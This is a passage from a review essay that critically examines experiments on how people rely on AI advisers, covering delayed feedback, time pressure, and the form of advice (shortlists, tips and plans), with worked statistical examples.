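Testing whether attack timing and result are related, using only these four numbers, gives χ²(1) = 8.01, the published figure. But the numbers appear to include every game, whether or not the player changed timing in the next one. The same reconstruction for the overall strategies gives 122 games, and 26 players with six games each have at most 130 pairs of consecutive games. If all 122 were switches, players would have changed strategy almost every time, but Parakh and Feigh report that many did not.

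The significant interaction is therefore good evidence that early attacks were associated with bad results, but not that bad results made people delay their attacks. The paper's charts of the moves between games do show frequent changes of that kind, but testing the claim would require comparing the share of players who switched after a loss with the share who switched after a win.

Players who lost after attacking early and then waited longer also look more sensible in light of the results. Two-thirds of the games with an early attack ended badly, compared with about a quarter of those with a late attack. Difficulty may account for some of the gap, if players were more likely both to attack early and to lose in harder games. Even so, it is hard to call waiting longer a mistake when players who attacked late usually won.

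The first finding has the same weakness. The reconstructed counts contain 20 bad games played with the risk-seeking strategy and only four with the loss-averse one, so the larger coefficient for risk-seeking players at least partly reflects how many of them lost.

### Caution after large losses

For the third analysis, Parakh and Feigh treated the strategies S-0 to S-4 as an ordered scale and measured how far each player moved along it between games. A move from S-4 to S-1 counts as −3, a shift towards risk. They left out erratic games because these have no position on the scale.

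Players' shifts after losses (scores of −1 or lower) did not differ significantly from their shifts after wins (1 or higher; p = .135, r = −.17). But players moved significantly further towards caution after large losses (−4 or lower) than after large wins (4 or higher; p = .043, r = −.30). These values of r mean that a shift picked at random after a loss had about a 58% chance of being more cautious than one picked after a win, and about a 65% chance when only large losses and large wins were compared, with ties counted as half.

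Parakh and Feigh looked at large losses separately because players could anticipate them even though the final box showed 0. They conclude that the severity of a loss plays a critical role. But 65% and 58% are not far apart, and the large losses are also part of the first comparison. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn against this inference, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two effects differ. To claim a difference, researchers have to test the effects against each other.

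Some of the shift would probably have appeared even if players had ignored their scores. Risk-seeking players are at one end of the scale and can move only towards caution, while loss-averse players are at the other end and can move only towards risk. On the reconstructed counts, players were risk-seeking in 20 of the 63 bad games and eight of the 59 good ones, and loss-averse in four of the bad games and eight of the good ones. Ordinary variation from one game to the next would therefore look like caution after losses and boldness after wins.

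The term "loss-averse" also suggests more than the data support. Loss aversion usually means giving a possible loss more weight than an equal gain when choosing. *Presence and Effects of Loss Aversion in an Adventure Video Game* tested this with 300 participants, who wagered gold at various ratios of winnings to losses and showed a strong bias towards avoiding losses. Players in the carrier game, however, were reacting to a loss that had already happened. Studies of risk-taking after losing money have had mixed results. A player who keeps more aircraft at home after a heavy defeat may simply have learned that the carrier is easy to sink.

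### Did players blame the wrong adviser?

Parakh and Feigh interpret the results as misplaced blame, a bias in how people attribute errors when feedback is delayed. Players saw their score only after a series of linked decisions that involved both advisers, so they struggled to tell which decisions had caused a defeat. They changed when they attacked, although changing how they defended would have helped more.

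One difficulty is that both regions draw on the same five aircraft, so a player who delays the attack also keeps aircraft available for defence. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have blamed their losses on weak defence and held aircraft back for that reason. Those players would have found the right problem but chosen a weak remedy, which is a different mistake from blaming the offence adviser. Similarly, a player who kept sending defenders immediately and together may have been following the defence adviser's repeated advice rather than misjudging the last game.

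Asking people whom they blame would separate these possibilities. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg did this with a simulated drive to work in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. A person and an AI system share a car but have different information. The person has information about road closures, and the AI system has information about traffic. At one point, the person decides who will drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys in which the car arrived late and rated how responsible the person and the AI system each were, from 0 to 100.

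The 16 journeys formed eight pairs. Within a pair, the car took the same route and the person made the same decision, but the other decision would have got them to work on time in only one version. Any difference in ratings within a pair must therefore come from what would have happened otherwise. Participants took this into account when they judged the person, but they judged the AI system mainly by how much it had actually contributed to the outcome. Participants were watching someone else's journey, and people may judge their own defeats differently. The paired design would still suit the carrier game well. Players could review two versions of a lost game, where a different defence would have saved the carrier in only one of them.

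Even if players did fail to find the cause of their losses, they were not necessarily biased against one adviser. *Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) studied how people learn from delayed results without AI advice. About 400 people searched an 11-by-11 grid for the most valuable of four targets. Each person had 40 attempts at the same grid, with up to 31 moves per attempt. The researchers compared them with computer models that assigned credit for a result in different ways. One model gave every move in an attempt equal credit. Another updated its estimates after each move, as many machine-learning systems do. It performed worse than people at first but better by the end.

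Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people new to a task behave most like the equal-credit model. Carrier players who held all their decisions equally responsible for a loss might change whichever was easiest to change, such as when to attack, without blaming the offence adviser. The evidence for equal credit is incomplete. In the simpler grids of the first experiment, the model came reasonably close to people in how often it found the best target (80% of attempts, against their 71%), but it took the shortest route there far less often (14%, against 66%). Nguyen and colleagues say their findings show how little is known about how people assign credit when feedback is delayed.

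### Comparisons the study lacks

If delayed feedback caused players' mistakes, people who received feedback after every decision should make fewer of them. Parakh and Feigh had no such group, and no one played with a single adviser or without a time limit. The same changes in strategy might have appeared in all of these conditions, or the clock might have caused them by leaving players no time to think about what had gone wrong. Players also change with practice, as the beer game showed, and after six games they are still early in that process. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise researchers to present their conclusions as tentative when they can't separate an effect from the passage of time.

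The effects of the conditions that did vary are hard to separate. Difficulty and adviser quality changed together, so a defeat with a poorly trained adviser might be due to bad advice or to a harder game. Difficulty also changed during the session, so a player who switched strategy may have been responding to the new game rather than to the last result. The analysis also combines players who saw confidence scores with players who didn't. The scores gave players a clue about whom to blame for a defeat, for example when the defence adviser was only 55% confident.

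The standard for a correct decision is also uncertain. Parakh and Feigh chose S-1 as the best strategy because it did best in the scenarios they used, but they say they have no formal proof. By the reconstructed counts, players used it in only three of the 122 games that were followed by another game. To identify attribution errors, Parakh and Feigh compared each player's decisions with a sequence of recommendations recorded when the AI systems played without a human. But a player who departed from that sequence reached a different state and received different advice, possibly in situations unlike any in the advisers' training. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that they judged some players against decisions those players never faced.

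Finally, the 122 games came from only 26 people, and games by the same person tend to be similar. The published models appear to treat the games as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example in which ten people are each measured twice. With a sample of ten, a correlation has to reach .63 to be statistically significant, but if a researcher treats the 20 measurements as 20 people, it has to reach only .44. Correcting for repeated games by the same person could easily make results with p-values such as .043 and .045 non-significant.

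### Hypotheses still untested

The 2025 design had a different main purpose, which was to find out what confidence scores do to players' mental models, reliance and trust. Parakh and colleagues proposed three hypotheses:

1. Confidence scores help people form an accurate idea of how competent the AI is overall, including whether it knows when it is likely to be wrong.
2. Confidence scores help people rely on the AI appropriately if they start with weak beliefs about the AI or the task.
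3. People trust the AI more if they have a higher *reliance calibration value*, the share of recommendations on which they accept confident advice or reject unconfident advice.

None of these has been tested. Testing the first two requires comparing players who saw the scores with players who didn't, but the results combine the two groups. An even split of the 26 players would leave 13 in each group, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Testing the third requires the trust ratings, which Parakh and Feigh collected but did not analyse.

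The unused answers could also help show whether players misplaced blame. After every game, players rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5 and said whether either had made a completely incorrect suggestion. They also described any moment when following an adviser exactly might have made them lose. The case for misplaced blame would be much stronger if players who began to attack later had also lost trust in the offence adviser or had named its suggestions as the cause of a defeat, and weaker if they had complained about the defence adviser.

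At the end of the session, players said whether 30 seconds per decision was too short, reasonable or more than enough. Without those answers, it is unclear how many of them were under time pressure.

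## Setting the clock: how time pressure is imposed and what it does

Players in the carrier game are under time pressure both because they have 30 seconds for each decision and because the battle continues while they think. Experimenters have also limited the total time for a set of decisions, and paid people only if they answered quickly. Each method gives people a different reason to hurry, and so a different reason to accept advice. This is partly why experiments on time pressure and reliance have produced conflicting results.

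### Four kinds of clock

A *deadline per decision* limits the time for each decision separately. Someone who has 10 seconds and answers in six can't use the other four on another decision, so working faster helps only to avoid a late answer.

A *total budget* covers many decisions. A person can use time saved on one decision for another, so accepting advice can be worthwhile even if it is slightly worse than the person's own answer would have been.

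A *bonus for speed* pays people to answer quickly, but they can still take longer if they are willing to lose the money. For example, if an experimenter pays only for right answers given within 30 seconds, a right answer after 31 seconds earns no more than a wrong one.

In a *changing world*, the situation develops while the person thinks, as the fire does in Brehmer and Nählinder's firefighting game. A second's delay may do almost no harm before a fire starts but a great deal just afterwards. Advice can also go out of date. If the defence adviser in the carrier game recommends sending two aircraft and another enemy appears while the player is typing, the player may accept advice that was right when given but no longer is.

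| Clock | What a saved second is worth | How to check that time is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline per decision | Nothing, once the answer is in | Count missed deadlines and answers close to the limit |
| Total budget | A second for another decision | Count the decisions people leave unfinished |
| Bonus for speed | Money, if it brings the answer under the limit | Count the right answers that come too late to earn the bonus |
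| Changing world | Depends on the state | Have a computer player make the same moves later and compare scores |

Online workers may have a reason to hurry even without any of these clocks. If they earn a flat fee for the study, finishing sooner raises their hourly pay, and accepting advice is often the quickest way to finish. A fixed session length removes this incentive.

### Choosing a limit and checking it

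Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. For half of the images, participants had a 10-second countdown. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), explains how the researchers chose this limit. They first used the keystroke-level model, which estimates how long it takes to operate an interface by adding up the times for each movement and each moment of mental preparation. Pilot participants found the resulting limit of about seven seconds too short, so the researchers raised it to 10 seconds, the average time per image of the fastest pilot participant.

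For longer tasks, experimenters can base time limits on the average time people take without one. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had people read seven documents about polluted water, decide whether a city should accept the polluter's offer, and write an essay defending the decision. Pilot participants took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers set limits of 10 and 30 minutes. They then ran three more pilots to confirm that people found 10 minutes too short and 30 minutes long enough.

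Average response times can mislead. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants took about 30 seconds per review on average with no limit, and about 20 seconds when they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. Haduong and Smith conclude that people had plenty of time and rushed anyway. But if decisions without a limit averaged 30 seconds, some probably took much longer, and the limit would have cut those short. Judging how much of the hurry was unnecessary would require the full distribution of response times.

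Experimenters also have to decide what happens when time runs out. In the drone-operator task in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), the next trial began even if the participant hadn't answered. This enforces the deadline but loses answers, probably more often on the trials people found hardest. Salatino and colleagues don't report how many answers they lost. Rosbach and colleagues blurred the image after three-quarters of the time had passed but still accepted late answers. This gave them an estimate for every image but made the limit less strict.

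In a cascaded task, the game continues even if the player misses a deadline, so missing one also counts as a move. The software might repeat the last order, do nothing or carry out the AI's recommendation. If it carries out the recommendation, a player who was too slow to respond will look like one who accepted the advice.

Response times show that people sped up, but not how pressed they felt. In the pathology experiment, the countdown hardly changed how sure people were of their estimates. Their average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without it and 3.63 with it. Asking people about time pressure after each block would have been a more direct check of how pressed they felt.

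### The arithmetic of a budget

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's label or open another screen and choose from 16 labels.

Suppose that accepting takes four seconds and solving alone takes 16. These times are assumptions for the sake of the example. Solving all 30 would take 480 seconds, but the budget is 300. Someone who solves *n* photographs and accepts advice on the rest needs

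16*n* + 4(30 − *n*) = 120 + 12*n* seconds.

Setting this equal to 300 gives *n* = 15. A person who wants to answer every item has to accept advice on at least half of them, regardless of skill.

Suppose the person working alone is right on 80% of the photographs and the AI is right on 70%. If the person solves one after another until time runs out, they finish 18 and get about 14 right. If they instead solve 15 and accept the AI's advice on the other 15, they get 12 + 10.5 = 22.5 right on average. Accepting advice from a less accurate AI therefore gains them about eight right answers.

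Four or five of the accepted labels will be wrong, and the usual measures count each of these as overreliance, even though the person had no time to check them all. A higher acceptance rate with 300 seconds than with 480 is therefore not evidence of a bias. The person could still choose which photographs to solve, and spend the time on those where the AI was most likely to be wrong. To judge reliance under a time limit, a researcher has to ask how well the person used their time across all the items.

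Holstein and colleagues make a similar argument formally. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving alone has an extra cost λ in time or effort. Let *P*_AI be the probability that the AI is right and *P*_H the probability that the person would be right alone. Accepting earns *P*_AI γ − (1 − *P*_AI)β on average, and solving earns *P*_H γ − (1 − *P*_H)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

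*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

For example, if a right answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would pay a penny to avoid the extra work, then λ/(γ + β) is 1/6. The person should accept the advice unless their own chance of being right is at least 17 percentage points higher than the AI's. If there isn't enough time for every item, λ also includes what the person could have earned by spending the same seconds on another item.

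The experiment varied pay and kept the five-minute limit the same for everyone. One group earned six pence for any right answer. A second group earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen to solve the item alone. A third earned three pence, plus six for solving alone, but the larger bonus applied only where the AI's confidence was low. The groups accepted advice on 51%, 13% and 20% of items respectively, and completed an average of 25.4, 26.9 and 23.6 photographs. A time limit alone therefore doesn't determine how much people rely on the AI, even when it is too short for them to finish the work, as it was here.

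Surprisingly, the second group completed the most items even though they chose to solve nearly all of them, which could not happen if solving took four times as long as accepting. Some participants said they chose to solve items only to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI, and solving those items would have been quick. People may also have studied a photograph for some time before accepting advice on it. Using this kind of arithmetic to judge reliance therefore requires measuring how long solving and accepting each take in the task being studied.

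Holstein and colleagues also report that the third group was more accurate than the first (65.3% against 64.3%, t = 5.04, p < .001). This result is doubtful because, with 60 people in each group, the published effect size of 0.09 corresponds to a t of about 0.5. The weighting in the analysis seems to have made the sample look much larger than it was. The difference in acceptance is large enough that this problem doesn't put it in doubt.

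### When the advice is on the screen from the start

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main comparison, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw no timers. Others saw the time left in the session and a timer for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when it expired, but people could still answer.

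| | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 86 s | 66% | n/a |
| No AI, timers | 44 s | 51% | n/a |
| Advice from the start, no timers | 76 s | 77% | 41% |
| Advice from the start, timers | 41 s | 74% | 59% |
| Answer-first, no timers | 79 s | 79% | 36% |
| Answer-first, timers | 55 s | 76% | 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. When people received advice from the start, overreliance rose significantly if they had timers (p = .008).

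Both groups had 20 minutes, so the timers changed how people used their time but not how much they had. Dividing 20 minutes by the average time per puzzle gives roughly 16 puzzles without timers and 29 with them. At 77% and 74% accuracy respectively, that is about 12 points against 22. The group with timers overrelied more often but got much more done. Overreliance did little harm partly because half of the recommendations that counted towards it were for medicines that worked and earned half marks.

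In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they had AI advice from the start, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = .13). Once people had worked with timers, they kept working quickly after the timers were removed. Alternating the two conditions can therefore lead experimenters to underestimate the effect of timers. Assigning each person to only one condition avoids this but requires more people.

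Rosbach and colleagues did alternate conditions, because pathologists are hard to recruit. Their participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers measured reliance as

|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|).

If a person's first estimate was 40%, the AI's was 60% and the person's final estimate was 50%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = .017).

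Part of that increase, from 0.48 to 0.54, could be noise rather than reliance on the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers even without advice. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate was 40%, the AI's was 60%, and the pathologist would have said 45% the second time anyway. The formula gives 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25, although the AI had no influence. A second estimate of 35%, which is further from the AI's, would still give 0.17. Rushed estimates are probably more variable, which could raise the score. Without AI, the average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown (one-tailed p = .045). A group that made both sets of estimates without AI would show how much of the increase is noise.

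Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a wrong recommendation replaced a right first answer. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test. Right answers turned into wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), which the researchers interpret as a sign that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

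### When people answer first

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied two time limits that most studies combine, one for giving a first answer and one for considering the AI's suggestion afterwards. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks in the answer-first format. They followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task.

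This seems to contradict the results with advice on the screen from the start, but both can be explained if people short of time choose whatever response takes the least work, as they may. Accepting advice is easiest when it is already there and they have no answer of their own. Once they have answered, it is easier to keep that answer than to take the time to compare it with the advice.

Swaroop and colleagues' results weakly support the same pattern. Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice from the start, but by only 8 points in the answer-first format. However, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 9 points in this 10-point difference, so the format may not have changed the effect of timers.

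Haduong and Smith's results are harder to explain this way. They showed 302 people 24 hotel reviews each, always in the answer-first format. For a third of the reviews, a right answer earned 50 cents. For another third, participants also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they were right within 30 seconds. One group saw only the AI's verdict, a second also saw the words that most influenced that verdict, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

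Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong. Among people who saw explanations, both rates fell under the time limit, significantly so for explanations written by ChatGPT (p < .01 for each). Haduong and Smith conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI, but more reliance would have raised the first rate. If both rates really fell, people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The evidence is stronger for the fall in the second rate, because the regression models found no clear effect of pressure on the first.

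By contrast, people took 40% longer over their first answers when a mistake would cost them 80 cents, though their accuracy hardly changed. Time limits that come with bonuses or penalties can therefore push people to speed up and slow down at the same time. To find out what the limit itself does, an experimenter should offer the same payments with and without it.

### Studies that measured something else

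Some experiments are cited in this literature as evidence about reliance although they did not measure it. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with and without AI recommendations. Participants had either 15 or four seconds for each decision. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, and others required weighing a military gain against a risk to civilians. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

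Participants' ratings of their own responsibility averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with four (p = .01). They averaged 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it (p = .002). Salatino and colleagues had predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI, and they interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as consistent with that. But people might also feel less responsible for a four-second decision because they had little time to think, with or without AI advice. The prediction remains untested because the paper reports only how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The data to test it may exist, since the software must have had a recommendation for each trial with AI.

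Salatino and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which people screened X-rays of luggage in 4.5 or nine seconds, as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example of reduced reliance, so either summary alone would mislead a reader about how settled the question is. Both could be accurate if people followed many wrong recommendations under the shorter limit but relied on the system less overall.

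Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) that measured reliance more directly. People received automated advice while assigning unmanned vehicles to missions, and they caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

### Why the same limit can have different effects

Part of the disagreement comes from how long it takes to check advice, since the same time limit could be long enough to check one kind of advice and too short for another. In the alien puzzles, the AI named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, and people could check this against the rules on the screen. Checking an estimate that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells would mean counting them, which can't be done in 10 seconds. A pathologist with a countdown can decide how much weight to give the AI's number, but can't find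 out whether it is right.

Item difficulty matters for the same reason. Swaroop and colleagues separately analyzed people who tended to overrely on the AI. With timers on the screen, these people got 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice from the start and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first took longer and did not improve their accuracy. Because this analysis was exploratory and covered only some of the participants, it is more a reason to vary difficulty in a new experiment than a finding to build on.

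Expertise also changes how much people risk by accepting advice. In the pathology experiment, participants placed their experience in one of four bands, from under five years to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, about as much as the countdown raised it. This is only a correlation, and older pathologists may differ in other ways. But an experienced person can often produce a reasonable answer quickly, and so needs the AI less when time is short.

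People judging hotel reviews had much less skill of their own to rely on. Haduong and Smith chose the task because people get only about 55% right, close to guessing, and they selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Copying the AI therefore barely changes a hurried person's accuracy. The experiment can show that a time limit changes behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether the change would be harmful with a better adviser or a more capable person.

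### When time spent now is gone later

Nearly all of these experiments use one-step tasks. A total time budget links the items, because time used on one leaves less for the rest, but a wrong answer doesn't make the next photograph harder.

The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues is closer to a task with linked stages, since time spent reading can't be used for writing. Its 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot, which had access to all the documents, for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. The researchers scored essays mainly by counting valid arguments and references to the documents, and subtracted points for errors.

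With 10 minutes to write an essay, people who had the chatbot only at the start scored 3.80 on average, those who had it throughout scored 3.49, and those without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, the order tended to reverse, and people who began on their own wrote better essays. The effect of when people had the chatbot depended on how much time they were given (p < .001).

A likely reason is that the chatbot saved reading time, which mattered only when time was short. With half an hour, people could read the documents themselves, and those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of them than people without it. In an article for the University of Chicago, Fu adds that extra time led people who began alone to include many more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, but made little difference to people who had it from the start. The experiment measured the quality of the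 essays, not whether people accepted particular pieces of advice, so it shows when the chatbot's help is useful but not how much people relied on it.

An invented example shows why the type of clock matters more when decisions are linked. A player has 60 seconds to make three decisions. Accepting advice takes five seconds. Checking it takes 25 seconds and reveals any mistake, which the player can then correct. The advice has a 20% chance of being wrong at each decision. Following wrong advice loses the player 10 points at the first decision, five at the second and one at the third, because earlier mistakes affect more of the later decisions.

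| Clock and plan | Advice accepted unchecked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per decision | All three | 3.2 points |
| 60 seconds in total, check the first two | Third only | 0.2 points |
| 60 seconds in total, check the last two | First only | 2.0 points |

When each decision has its own deadline, the player can't check any recommendations, even though the three limits add up to the same 60 seconds as the total budget. With a total budget, the player can check two, and the result depends on which two. The last two plans have the same acceptance rate, but one loses ten times as many points as the other. Reporting only how often people accepted advice would hide this difference.

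A player with a single time limit for all decisions can also create their own time pressure. Someone who hesitates for 45 seconds of a 60-second limit over the first decision has 15 seconds left and must accept the next two recommendations unchecked. A researcher who looked only at those two decisions would conclude that the player readily accepts advice, when the cause was hesitation over the first. The software should therefore record both the time remaining at each decision and the time spent on it.

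Comparing hurried and unhurried decisions within an episode doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because people who run short of time may be less skilled or may have reached harder situations, and either could make them accept more advice. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to a short or long time budget at the start and comparing whole episodes. Even then, the two groups will soon be in different states, so a difference in how often they accept advice at the fifth decision may reflect the effects of their earlier decisions as well as time pressure.

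## Designing the AI advisers and their advice

The form of an AI adviser's advice partly determines how much of it a player can check before time runs out. The adviser can recommend one action at each step, give a general tip before the episode, set out a complete plan, or restrict the player to a shortlist of actions.

| Form | What the courier receives | What the courier still has to work out |
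|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Sort the van now" | Whether to accept it |
| Tip | "Sorting early pays off" | When to sort, and how to use the sorted van |
| Plan | "Sort in hour 1, then follow the new route in hours 2 and 3" | Whether the plan still fits if something changes |
| Shortlist | "Sort, or deliver to the nearest street", with other options locked | Which permitted action to take |

The experimenter also has to decide whether advice appears automatically or on request, whether it comes with a confidence score, and whether its mistakes are planned or come from an imperfect trained system.

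### A shortlist of permitted actions

The wildfire game by Straitouri and colleagues takes place in a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire dies out. The AI system learned the game by playing alone, and it rates each burning tile by estimating how well the rest of the game will go if the player puts out that tile next.

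To make a shortlist, the software rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then permits every action within a set margin, ε, of the best. In this invented example, the AI has estimated how many more tiles will burn after each of four possible actions:

| Tile to put out | Estimated further losses | Rescaled score | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
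| A | 20 | 1.00 | Permitted | Permitted |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | Permitted | Permitted |
| C | 28 | 0.60 | Blocked | Permitted |
| D | 40 | 0 | Blocked | Blocked |

A margin of 0 leaves the player only the top action, so the AI is in effect playing alone, while a margin of 1 allows any action.

Because of the rescaling, the same margin can be strict in one state and loose in another. If the four estimates were 20, 20.5, 21 and 22, the rescaled scores would be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. A margin of 0.1 would then exclude the second action, which is only half a tile worse than the best, although in the first example it allowed an action that was a whole tile worse. Straitouri and colleagues used one margin for every state and suggest that varying it could improve results.

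The best margin has to be found by experiment. To make the search easier, the software adds a small random boost to every score except the highest, so the average result, *V*, changes gradually with the margin:

|*V*(ε) − *V*(ε′)| ≤ *L*|ε − ε′|.

The search can therefore test the middle of each half of the range, discard parts that perform clearly worse, and divide the rest again. The guarantee is very loose because the settings used in the game give an *L* of more than a million. Straitouri and colleagues ran the search with *L* = 150, and it still found the best margin in their data.

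The 1,600 participants played 10 games each, with 400 games at each margin. At the best margin, the game's reward was 29.65% better than when people played alone and 2.31% better than when the AI played alone. The reward roughly counts the tiles lost, so if the AI lost 40 tiles on average, a 2.31% improvement would save about one tile.

A margin of 0 reproduces the AI alone and a margin of 1 reproduces the person alone, so with enough games the best margin can't do worse than either. The open question was how much better it would do. Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margins (0.08 to 0.12) using the same games in which they measured the advantage, which favours margins that did well by luck. Several margins beat the AI, so the advantage is probably real, but testing one fixed margin on a new group of players would give a fairer estimate of its size.

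Players could not override the system, even when it wrongly blocked the best tile. The experiment therefore shows that a shortlist can improve a team's results, but not whether people know when to follow advice. Letting players unlock a blocked tile with an extra click would reveal more about how they rely on the system.

Players also seem to have been under no time pressure, since the fire spreads only after the player acts and Straitouri and colleagues report no deadline for a move. A shortlist might be more useful with a deadline because it leaves the player fewer options to compare, but that would need a separate test.

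### A tip for the whole game

Players can ignore a tip, and in a task with linked decisions they may fail to follow one even when they want to. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tested tips in a kitchen-management game. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to virtual workers and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. After two rounds the chef leaves, and the player has to manage four more rounds with only a sous-chef, who cooks a burger in eight steps, and a server, who takes 12.

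To find a useful tip, the researchers first recorded 172 people playing without one. They then trained an AI system to estimate the value of each action, including its effects on later steps. For each possible tip, their program went through the recorded decisions of the weakest quarter of players and calculated how much value the tip would have added:

gain = average over games of Σₜ [*Q*(*s*ₜ, action with the tip) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, action taken)].

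Here *Q* is the estimated value of an action in state *s*ₜ. For a courier who never sorts the van, a tip to sort it in the first hour gains 14 − 12 = 2 parcels. A tip to sort it in the second hour loses one parcel, because sorting is then worth 7 and delivering 8.

The program's choice was "Server should cook twice". This sounds wrong, because the server is slow at cooking and players have just learned in the earlier rounds to keep the server away from it. But it frees the sous-chef for plating later, and a player can't reach the minimum of 34 steps without it. The tip that earlier players chose most often, with 28% of their votes, was "Server should cook once". A third tip came from a simpler program that looked for actions common in optimal play, whether or not they mattered much to the result. The researchers divided 1,011 new players into four groups:

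| Tip after the chef left | Average steps in the last round | Reached 34 steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | 37.14 | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | 38.37 | Under 1% |
| None | 37.82 | Under 1% |

The best tip saved less than one step on average, but it sped up learning. Players who had it averaged 37.77 steps in their second round without the chef, about the same as players with no tip averaged in their fourth. The third tip is part of optimal play, yet players who received it did worse than those with no tip. Correct advice can therefore hurt performance if it draws attention away from the decisions that matter.

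Between 24% and 48% of players followed the program's tip, depending on the round, compared with 83–88% for the earlier players' tip. Players didn't know where their tip came from, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain the difference. Players with no tip had the server cook once, as the earlier players' tip advised, at a similar rate. Reporting only that 88% of people followed that tip would therefore overstate its influence.

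In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri examined comments from the 247 players who had received the program's tip to learn why players didn't follow it. Many found it counterintuitive. Others lost count of how often the server had cooked, weren't sure whether chopping counted as cooking, or worried that experimenting would cost them their bonus. Even a player who believed the tip could fail to use it, because "Server should cook twice" doesn't specify which burgers the server should cook, when to start, or what the sous-chef should do meanwhile.

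People who applied the tip poorly got worse results and concluded that the tip was bad. One player followed it in the first round and took 41 steps, then went back to having the server cook once and took 38 steps in each remaining round. About half of the group followed the tip by the end, but only 19% reached the minimum number of steps, so roughly three in five of those who followed it still fell short.

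In a follow-up with 60 new players, 65% agreed that the tip had put them off at some point because it was counterintuitive, 57% blamed bad results, and 47% said they had trouble working out how to apply it. Before each round, Lee and Sinchaisri asked the players whether they intended to follow the tip. Their answers did not correlate significantly with what they did in the first two rounds, and correlated only modestly in the last two (r = .29 and .32). Rejecting advice in a one-step task is a reasonable sign of disagreement, because accepting it takes a single click, but a player who doesn't follow a tip might still agree with it completely.

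### Advice for people who follow only some of it

A player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest that this might be the more valuable advice in the short term if the 34-step solution is much harder to find. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) formalizes a similar idea in a model with an *adherence level*, the degree to which a person follows the recommendations instead of their usual habits. The goal is to find the recommendations that give the best result at that level.

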